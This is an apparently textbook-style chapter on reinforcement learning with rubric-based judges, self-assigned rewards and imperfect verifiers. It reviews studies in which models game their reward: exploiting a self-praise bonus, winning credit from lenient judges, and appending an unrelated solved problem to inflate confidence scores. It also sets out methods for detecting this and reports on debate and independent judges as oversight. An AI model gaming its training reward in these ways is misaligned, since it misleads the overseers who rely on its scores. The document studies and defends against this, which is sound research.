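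A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that a judge's weakness causes the harm. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between updates 68 and 478. The exploitation started sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature. Ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score of their 4-billion-weight model from 42.8% to 47.4%, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1%.

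### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the starting model with the one trained on medical questions using the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on about 86% of questions when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on about 78% when it graded without them.

| Rating without a rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
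|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer needs, but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might add. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

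A stronger judge still reduced the decline in quality. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered overall quality by about 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science, while training with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B lowered it by about 1 and 0.3 points. On HealthBench's questions, quality in medicine fell by only 0.24 points with the stronger judge.

No doctors took part in the comparison without rubrics. The panel's instructions were to rate conciseness and count false claims, which the rubrics mostly ignored. A patient might value completeness over conciseness, but the drop in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

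### Change the rubric at every update

A model can exploit a fixed rubric because the same trick earns marks every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every update. It scores all attempts at a task in that update with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

To measure the effect, every 20 updates they had two judges grade the same answers to questions from outside the training set. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, was cheap enough to grade every attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much and served only as a check. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges would produce a steady gap between their scores, so it couldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

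In the medical run without dropout, the independent judge's score for a model with 8 billion weights peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In the table, "late" means the average between updates 400 and 600.

| Independent judge's score | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best, full rubric | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Best, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 69.8% |
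| Late, full rubric | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Late, about half the criteria dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would produce a much better model than using dropout and continuing to train. Dropout is therefore most useful when nobody can tell exactly where the peak is.

Smaller models also benefited, though not at every setting, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similarly worded criteria as a group worked better than dropping them separately, because a near-duplicate left in place can keep rewarding the same trick. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts made hacking worse. These results also come from one run per setting.

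### When human experts noticed an improvement

The studies described so far used models to judge models. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) also used human judges, who had taken no part in the reward. The team used a model to extract 6,872 research goals from machine learning papers, along with ten criteria for each goal based on what the papers' researchers had done. The judge that gave the reward was a frozen copy of the starting model, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. It was given the criteria and a reference plan, while the model in training was given only the goal.

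Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the other plan for two. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

| Question to the experts | Chose the trained model |
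|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training improved the plans, but unevenly. The plans became more complicated, and as training went on, the judge gave them better marks for cost and effort while a stronger model gave them worse ones. The experts rated the plans without carrying them out, so they could only predict the results.

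In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) report a larger preference in medicine. They trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated consultations, in which another model played the patient. As in the example above, one patient has swollen lips from lisinopril, but names the drug only if the doctor asks. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the true diagnosis. It rated 26 aspects of each consultation on a five-point scale, with the most weight on treatment plans and diagnosis. It then subtracted up to three points for failures such as invented facts, harmful advice, missed warning signs and long conversations.

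Board-certified clinicians compared the systems on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained system overall in 87.6% of cases and preferred its treatment plans in 75.3%. In a separate test with deceptive or difficult patients, which a model graded, the rate of missed warning signs fell from 45.5% to 31.5%, while the rate of underestimating urgency stayed at about 4%. All of this took place in simulation, and Liévin and colleagues accept that only a trial with real patients can show whether the training helps them.

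These two projects differ from Mahmoud's in ways that may explain the better results. Both penalised length and gave the judge a reference to compare the work with, in addition to the criteria. The reference was a plan based on the original paper in one project and the true diagnosis in the other. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words and chose the model from update 100, shortly before the judge's scores began to diverge from a stronger model's. The medical rubric also had large penalties for mistakes. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, and human experts might also have rated Mahmoud's answers differently from the panel.

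### When the judge is weaker than the model

As models improve, trainers may run out of judges stronger than the models they are training. A weak judge's errors mostly favour the model, which makes them more dangerous than random errors. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 30 billion weights as a possible medical judge. It wrongly gave credit for 37% of the criteria and wrongly refused credit for only 1%. Goel and colleagues found similar leniency in small judges, and reduced it by making the judge list a plan's weaknesses before marking it.

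The evidence so far suggests that hacking depends mostly on the judge's own ability, rather than on how far the model has overtaken it. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to train models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose by about 25 points in each case. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found faster hacking with weaker judges from the same family. It also cites a study of creative writing in which the size of the reward model mattered most, even when the reward model was far larger than the model in training.

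But none of this shows what happens when the judge can't follow the work at all. Even the one smaller judge in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* could solve the problems about as well as the model it graded. *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that human graders may mark down a good answer because they don't understand it, which would hold the model back. Researchers call the problem of supervising a more capable system scalable oversight.

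One proposal is to have the stronger model help with the judging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two copies of a model argue, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each copy has a reason to point out the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The paper reports less reward hacking than without debate, but the method still depends on the judge recognising a sound objection.

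### Keep a second judge out of training

A trainer who watches only the training judge's score won't know when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, that score peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. A second judge adds modestly to the cost because it grades only a sample. In the medical run, if a judge that costs 20 times as much as the training judge graded 300 answers every 25 updates, it would add about 11% to the cost of judging.

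Another check takes less compute and needs no second judge. The trainer gives the model the rubric, has it write an answer, and measures how much less probable that answer is when the model doesn't see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 updates of when the panel's score peaked. But this check measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out.

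A practical procedure would be:

1. Choose an independent judge from a different model family and never use its scores as a reward. Set aside a fixed group of tasks, preferably from a different source than the training tasks.
2. Every 20 or 25 updates, grade the same answers with both judges and the full rubric. Also have the independent judge compare them with the starting model's answers without the rubric.
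3. Plot all three results. Ignore a steady gap, but stop if the training judge's score keeps rising while either of the others falls over several checks. Go back to the version from before the fall.
4. Read the answers on which the results disagree. If the training judge credited things that weren't there, use a better judge or split the criteria into smaller parts. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports gains on medical tasks from checking explicitly that the required content is present. If the judges agree about the criteria but the comparison without the rubric has turned against the new answers, add penalties for whatever got worse. Then resume training.
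5. Before using the model, ask human experts to compare its work with the starting model's on new tasks. By then the independent judge has influenced which version the trainer kept, so it is no longer fully independent. Goel and colleagues note that for the most capable models, which have no stronger judge, experts would have to do the earlier checks as well. Some hacks may still appear only in a live product, as a later section describes.

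## Let a model reward itself when no answer is known

For an unsolved maths problem, or for many new questions that nobody has had time to answer, a trainer may have neither an answer key nor a reliable judge. Training still requires a score for each attempt, so researchers have tried computing one from the model's own output.

### Two rewards from the model's own output

**The first is agreement with the majority.** Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their version test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Each round has four steps:

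1. The model makes 64 attempts at a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and finds the most common one.
3. Attempts that gave this answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the attempts, and the updated model votes again in the next round.

The program has to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers but hard for essays or code, since two pieces of code can do the same job with different text.

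**The second is confidence.** An attempt scores higher when the model's next-token probabilities were more concentrated as it wrote. One measure is entropy, the average information H(p) from earlier, calculated over all possible next tokens. It is low when the model strongly favours one token. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses low entropy as the only reward and reports gains for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models.

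Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a related measure called self-certainty. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities pⱼ, the score at each position is

−(1/V) · Σⱼ log(V · pⱼ)

The confidence score is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it grows as their probabilities become less equal. The reward is the average score over the attempt. The model makes seven attempts at each problem, and GRPO makes the more confident ones more probable.

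### The same vote on two questions

Suppose a model answers "12" to one question 60% of the time and "15" otherwise, and 12 is correct. It answers "7" to a second question 60% of the time and "9" otherwise, but 9 is correct.

In a typical group of ten attempts at either question, six give the same answer. The average reward is 0.6, so those six get an advantage of +0.4 and the other four get −0.6. This makes the correct answer more likely on the first question, but on the second it rewards the error and penalises the four correct attempts.

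He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show where this leads. Each update raises the odds of the majority answer, and if that answer stays the same from round to round, its probability approaches 100%. If each round doubles the odds, the two questions develop like this:

| Round | Correct on the first question | Correct on the second question | Average reward on either |
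|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 0.96 |

The rewards are identical, so a trainer who sees only the rewards can't tell which question is going wrong.

Increasing the number of votes from three to 63 raises the chance that the majority is correct from 65% to about 95% on the first question, but lowers it from 35% to about 5% on the second. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for questions with two possible answers, more votes quickly remove the chance of picking the model's less common answer but can't correct an answer that is both common and wrong. Finding such errors generally takes outside information.

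Both rewards are calculated from the model's own output, so they add no new information about the correct answer. They reinforce the answers the model already favours. He et al. saw this when they used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

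### Why the early gains can be real

Sharpening is useful when a model's most common answer is usually correct but the model doesn't give it reliably. In Zuo and colleagues' main example, a Qwen maths model with 7 billion weights improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Early in the AIME run, the majority answer was correct for 37% of the questions. A model that always gave its majority answer would have scored about 37%, so sharpening could account for most of the rise to 40.2%.

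Zuo and colleagues also point out that a wrong majority answer does less damage when the other answers are scattered. If the majority answer is 7 and the correct answer is 9, an attempt with the answer 3 still correctly gets a reward of 0. As a result, 92% of the early rewards matched those an answer key would have given. But the model was wrong in about 87% of its attempts, so giving every attempt a 0 would have been nearly as accurate and would have taught the model nothing.

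However, sharpening the model's answers to each question separately doesn't explain all the results. When He and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight model before and after this training, the original model's majority answer over 1,024 attempts was correct 50.8% of the time, while the trained model was correct in 68.1% of single attempts. (They label the test AIME 2024, but the scores match Zuo and colleagues' results for AMC, an easier competition.) Training on one question must have helped the model answer others, which also improved the later votes.

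Some of what carries over is probably basic good habits, such as finishing answers in the expected format. Before training, a 1.5-billion-weight model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. The gap is so small that something other than difficulty must have been holding the model back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training on each difficulty level separately, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems and 39.2% of the hardest, and its answers to the easiest took about 620 tokens. These habits make a model more useful, but further training can't repeat the gain once the model has learned them.

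He and colleagues found further evidence for this. They picked 32 problems on which a model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and trained the model to agree with that answer. Its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. The model can't have learned the correct answers from these rewards. Even random rewards have improved some models, as the next section describes.

For a while, rewarding a model's confidence can also work as well as grading its answers against a key. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on 7,500 maths problems. They used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, to test whether the gains carried over to another subject.

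| Reward | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Answer key | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% |

According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a low-entropy reward is informative only when the base model already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the tasks in question.

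### When accuracy collapses

He and colleagues call rewards like these intrinsic because they come entirely from the model. They call a reward external if it comes from something else, such as running a program, even if no person supplies answers. Their main experiments used intrinsic rewards to train a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 maths problems.

At first, majority voting matched or beat training with an answer key on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the self-assigned reward kept rising. The researchers tested five intrinsic rewards and varied four training settings, and performance eventually declined in nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

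The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens led to answers that were too brief, because every extra token makes the product smaller. The entropy rewards led to repetition, since repeating predictable text is an easy way to lower average entropy. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly.

Over 600 updates, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. It was also stable on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, which may explain why test-time training has worked well on small benchmarks.

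Whether and when training collapsed also depended on the starting model. A Llama base model with 8 billion weights collapsed by update 40, and a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion weights by update 200. A Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Larger models in the same family collapsed sooner, so stronger models may not be safer. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gained more, but they trained on much smaller sets of questions.

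He and colleagues also propose using how soon a base model collapses as a quick test of how much it will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more, and the test used less than a fifth of the tokens of full training. Measuring collapse requires an answer key, because they define it as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, even though they describe the test as needing no correct answers.

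Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found the same rise and fall in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with each of four confidence rewards. With the best reward, the model scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, slightly above the 15.4% that GRPO with real tests reached after 100. Scores then levelled off or declined under all four rewards, and with self-certainty the score was down to 9.3% by update 200. Starting with a confidence reward and then switching to real tests was not significantly better than using the tests from the beginning.

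This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who saw no reward hacking when the model in training measured its self-certainty. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, while Jin and colleagues did not. A study by He and colleagues found that this penalty prevented collapse when the reward was self-certainty, but not with the other intrinsic rewards.

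Zhao and colleagues saw reward hacking when a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text raised the average confidence, and accuracy collapsed.

### Why collapse spreads from one question to another

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses the weights that all questions share to explain why 512 problems are more dangerous than 32, and why some collapsed models give the same answer to everything. Some changes to these weights push every answer the same way, for example towards shorter answers or a particular number. Sharpening each question separately doesn't explain either result.

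Ding's simplest model has questions with two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and three votes on each. If the model says yes with probability p, the average push towards yes is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose the model says yes 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another. The pushes toward yes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel out in the shared weights. Suppose random variation in training then raises both probabilities by two points, to 62% and 42%. The pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. They no longer cancel, and the net push increases the bias toward yes on both questions.

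If the model is already confident, the bias shrinks instead. When the probabilities of yes are 90% and 10%, the two pushes again cancel. The same two-point rise, to 92% and 12%, changes the pushes to +0.062 and −0.080. Their sum is negative, so both questions move back towards no. The bias grows only while the probabilities are between about 21% and 79%.

Training is therefore a race. As the model becomes confident about each question, it leaves the range in which a shared bias can grow. With more questions, each one comes up less often and takes longer to settle, but every update can still add to the bias. Ding estimates the critical number of questions as

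N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here λ measures how strongly the shared weights move each answer, δ is the size of the initial random bias, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Halving λ roughly quadruples the number of questions training can safely use.

In simulations where the majority was initially correct on 80% of questions, accuracy stayed near 80% for values below the critical number and fell to chance (50%) for values well above it. The self-assigned reward approached 1 in both cases. The critical number was about 540 in one setting, close to He and colleagues' threshold, but ranged from 60 to 8,740 in others. The simulations therefore explain why a threshold exists but don't predict where it lies for a language model.

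Ding then trained a small neural network to predict whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The ordinary network collapsed more often when it had more training questions or started out less confident. A second version processed the digits twice, once with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, which cancelled any general bias towards yes. This version never collapsed, but the collapse returned when Ding put a shared bias back in.

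This is good evidence of the cause in that network, but the fix relies on a special feature of the task, that swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer. Ding also tried a more general fix, a bonus for keeping yes and no answers balanced across questions. The answers stayed balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the sums.

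Measurements taken before training didn't reliably predict which networks would collapse, and were right no more often than always predicting collapse. Ding didn't test pretrained language models, where the problem first appeared, so the explanation still needs to be tested on them.

### How to notice trouble in time

The clearest warning is a self-assigned reward that rises while accuracy falls on a small set of questions with known answers. The trainer can also use this set to decide when to stop and which version to keep, as with the independent judge in the previous section. With 100 questions and one attempt at each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. That many questions can reveal a collapse, but detecting a slow decline would take several hundred.

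The trainer can also check for signs that don't require an answer key, by counting how often the most common final answer appears across unrelated questions and looking for repetition or a sudden change in answer length. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by update 100, while answers from the model trained with real tests still averaged about 5,300.

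These signs can mislead, though. Answers also became much shorter in Zuo and colleagues' successful runs, and Ding's balanced network gave varied answers that were no better than guesses. A trainer with no known answers for the task can use similar questions that have them, but confidence may predict correctness well on one kind of question and poorly on another.

### Checks that bring in new information

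A model can still generate its own training signal if something outside it helps determine the reward. For example, a computer can run a program the model has written, or a proof checker such as Lean can test whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Two systems described by He and colleagues use such checks. *Absolute Zero* trains a model on programming tasks by executing code, without problems or solutions written by people. AlphaProof trained on millions of maths problems translated into formal language.

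Such a check can override the majority vote. On the second 60% question above, a short calculation in code could show that the answer is 9, even if most of the model's answers are 7. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to majority voting, where a common wrong answer otherwise gains votes each round.

Ordinary text can also supply known answers. In one group of methods that He and colleagues review, the model predicts the next part of a document and gets a reward if its prediction matches what the author wrote. However, predicting a document correctly is not the same as solving a new problem.

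He and colleagues tested a borderline case with a number puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, so no new facts came from outside, but checking a sum is much easier than finding one. Rewarding the model based on these checks worked much better than rewarding its confidence. Around update 200, the model began to exploit its own checking and the rewards became less accurate, but they later recovered. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

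Even a perfect check covers only part of what people want. Running a program shows what it does, but someone still has to decide whether it should do that. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

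## Check whether the reward is accurate enough to learn from

A verifier's false positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong attempts it passes, and its false negative rate (FN) is the share of correct attempts it fails.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison the survey cites, on MATH-500 problems, a rule-based checker had a false-positive rate of 0% and a false-negative rate of 10.4%, while a language-model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%.

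### One number for both errors

Let p be the true pass rate, before any verifier errors. A right attempt earns the reward with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP, so the average reward is

p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + pJ, where J = 1 − FP − FN

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward. The expected advantages are then

right attempt: (1 − FN) − (FP + pJ) = J(1 − p)

wrong attempt: FP − (FP + pJ) = −Jp

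A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p. The errors therefore multiply the expected update by J, which doesn't change its direction as long as J is positive. In the comparison above, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model judge. At J = 0, right attempts are no more likely to pass than wrong ones, and the average update is zero. When J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

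Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the speed of learning for a task with one right and one wrong answer:

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, including errors. If J is above zero, p keeps rising towards 1, so errors affect how fast the model learns but not the value p approaches.

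This result depends on several assumptions, chiefly that errors depend only on whether an attempt is right, not on how the model produced it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when this assumption fails, the update contains an extra term that pushes the model towards whatever style or content the errors favour. Averaging over more attempts doesn't remove this term. The formula also assumes small updates and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Rad and colleagues find that with that penalty, training settles below perfect accuracy, and the lower J is, the lower it settles.

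### When success is rare and the verifier makes errors

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks with a 1% pass rate, and the verifier has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. Although J is high, at 0.85, about 50 of the 59 rewarded attempts (85%) are wrong. Most rewards also went to wrong attempts in the earlier example of a verifier that misjudged 10% of attempts.

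On average, the update still favors right attempts, because they pass nine times in ten while wrong ones pass one time in twenty. With an average reward of 0.0585, each pass has an advantage of about +0.94 and each failure about −0.06. The advantages of the right attempts sum to +8.4. Those of the wrong attempts sum to −8.4, with +46.6 from lucky passes and −55.0 from about 940 failures.

It takes many attempts for those averages to emerge. Suppose some habit slightly raises the model's pass rate. Errors shrink the habit's effect on the average reward by a factor of J, while the variance of the reward changes from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q), where q is the new average reward. To detect the habit as clearly as with a perfect verifier, training needs more attempts by a factor of

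q(1 − q) / (J² · p(1 − p))

| Pass rate | Rewards that go to wrong attempts | Attempts needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 33% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 85% | 7.7 times |
| 0.1% | 98% | 67 times |

J was 0.85 in every row, so on hard tasks a trainer also needs to check which kind of error the verifier makes. At a 1% pass rate, training takes only 1.2 times as many attempts as with an error-free verifier if the false negative rate is 15% and there are no false positives, but 19 times as many if the false positive rate is 15% and there are no false negatives.

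False positives also make the reward look less sparse than it is. If 1% of attempts are correct, a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% raise the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one reward from 8% to 38%. In about four-fifths of the groups with a reward, only wrong attempts are rewarded.

### What happened when researchers added errors on purpose

Rad and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped test results at rates they chose. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. Each score below is an average over five runs.

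| FP | FN | J | Solved after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The order matches the theory, and at the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives. But every run stopped after 1,410 updates, so we can't tell whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. The collapse in the last row is much faster than a J of −0.1 would suggest. Rad and colleagues suggest that as a model gets worse, its answers may run past the length limit and automatically earn 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

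Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on 374 short Python problems, with three tests each. Their score is the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, minus a penalty for answers without a code block. It rose from 0.487 before training to a peak of 0.900 with correct test results.

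In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results in a group of 16 attempts with a fixed probability. The best score was 0.896 with 20% of groups reversed, 0.880 with 30%, 0.817 with 40% and 0.599 with 50%. Even at 50%, where J is zero, the model improved by 0.11. The noise did not affect the format penalty, so the model could still learn to produce a code block before it ran out of tokens.

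They also tried 25 combinations of error rates, with one random seed for all of them. These are nine of the best scores:

| | FP 5% | FP 30% | FP 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FN 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| FN 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| FN 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

Even the worst cell in the grid is 0.29 above the untrained model, but the format penalty probably accounts for a good part of that gain. J is zero in that cell, so on average the model can't have learned much about correctness from the tests. The grid alone therefore doesn't show that almost any verifier will do.

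The grid also used an unusual kind of error, in which two separate random draws decided whether all of a group's passes became failures and whether all its failures became passes. If only one change happened, every attempt got the same test result, and the group carried no information about correctness. If both did, the results were reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probabilities of these outcomes, so the grid can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge.

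Errors that reverse the rewards of a whole group do less harm than errors in single attempts. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when errors reversed whole groups and 0.864 when they affected attempts separately. A reversed group gives exactly the opposite update, which correct groups can cancel. Errors in single attempts change the ranking within a group, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can then distort the update further. The 0.864 score comes from only two runs, but a GLM model with 9 billion weights showed a similar gap.

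### Correct for known error rates

If a trainer knows both error rates, some algebra can undo their average effect. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces each reward R with

(R − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With an FP of 5% and an FN of 10%, the corrected reward is 1.12 for a pass and −0.06 for a failure. Right attempts then average 1 and wrong attempts average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But the correction doesn't show which attempts the verifier misjudged, and it magnifies random variation when J is small.

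The formula also has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it only shifts and scales the rewards. GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group average, and the scaling when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out that division.

Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate, FN. It gives a passing attempt a weight of FN and a failing one a weight of FN − 1, here +0.1 and −0.9. Right attempts get an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so on average training doesn't directly push them up or down. Wrong attempts average −0.85, or −J, so training makes them less likely, which makes right answers more likely. The correction could work poorly on tasks the model almost always fails, because its weights are equivalent to subtracting a baseline of 0.9 from the reward. When only 1% of attempts are right, the average reward is about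 0.06, and using 0.9 as the baseline instead makes the variance about fourteen times as large.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rule-based checker's rejections. Across four models, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Simply rewarding attempts that the small model approved did worse than the uncorrected checker for three of the four models.

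A harsher test made the errors depend on the answer's format. FP was 20% for every format, while FN was 5% for some and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered a 1.5-billion-weight model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was at least 0.35 for every format. The backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, which is surprisingly large for formulas that ignore format. Some of the gain may come from dropping GRPO's usual normalization. A run that drops it without applying a correction could test this.

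### Why studies disagree about harmless noise

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to researchers meaning different things by "noise". Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions at random, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Zhu and Kang, who call noisy data "destructive" in their title, instead replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Wrong reference answers reward the same mistake every time the question comes up. Cai and colleagues' forward correction also failed on this kind of error, even with the true error rates.

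The harm from reward errors also depends on the rest of the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues found that randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a penalty for drifting and without GRPO's usual cap on probability changes. Restoring the cap recovered about 6 points in a short test. Models also differ for reasons that J doesn't explain. A Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4.

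An error rate reported as harmless in one paper is therefore a poor guide for other projects. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Run a control with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao, Li and colleagues, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though J is zero for random rewards and training on them should achieve nothing. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points. Plesner and colleagues note that Qwen models improved with incorrect rewards too.

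According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains mostly failed to appear in Llama and OLMo models, some of which got worse, and largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. Later work offers three explanations:

- GRPO's cap on probability changes may stop random updates from cancelling, which strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen's maths models often reason in a style that resembles code, and this seems to help them.
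- The model may have seen the test. Given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while a Llama model could reconstruct 3.8%. On a benchmark the model hadn't seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Stronger models may benefit more in general. Supporters of this view calculate that the cap's effect is too small to carry a signal, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

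The studies used different prompts, models and settings for the cap, so the question remains open. The contamination result is the hardest to dismiss because it explains why the gains shrank on newer problems, but it doesn't show how remembered answers become more likely when the reward doesn't depend on them. In all three accounts, the improvement came from something already in the model.

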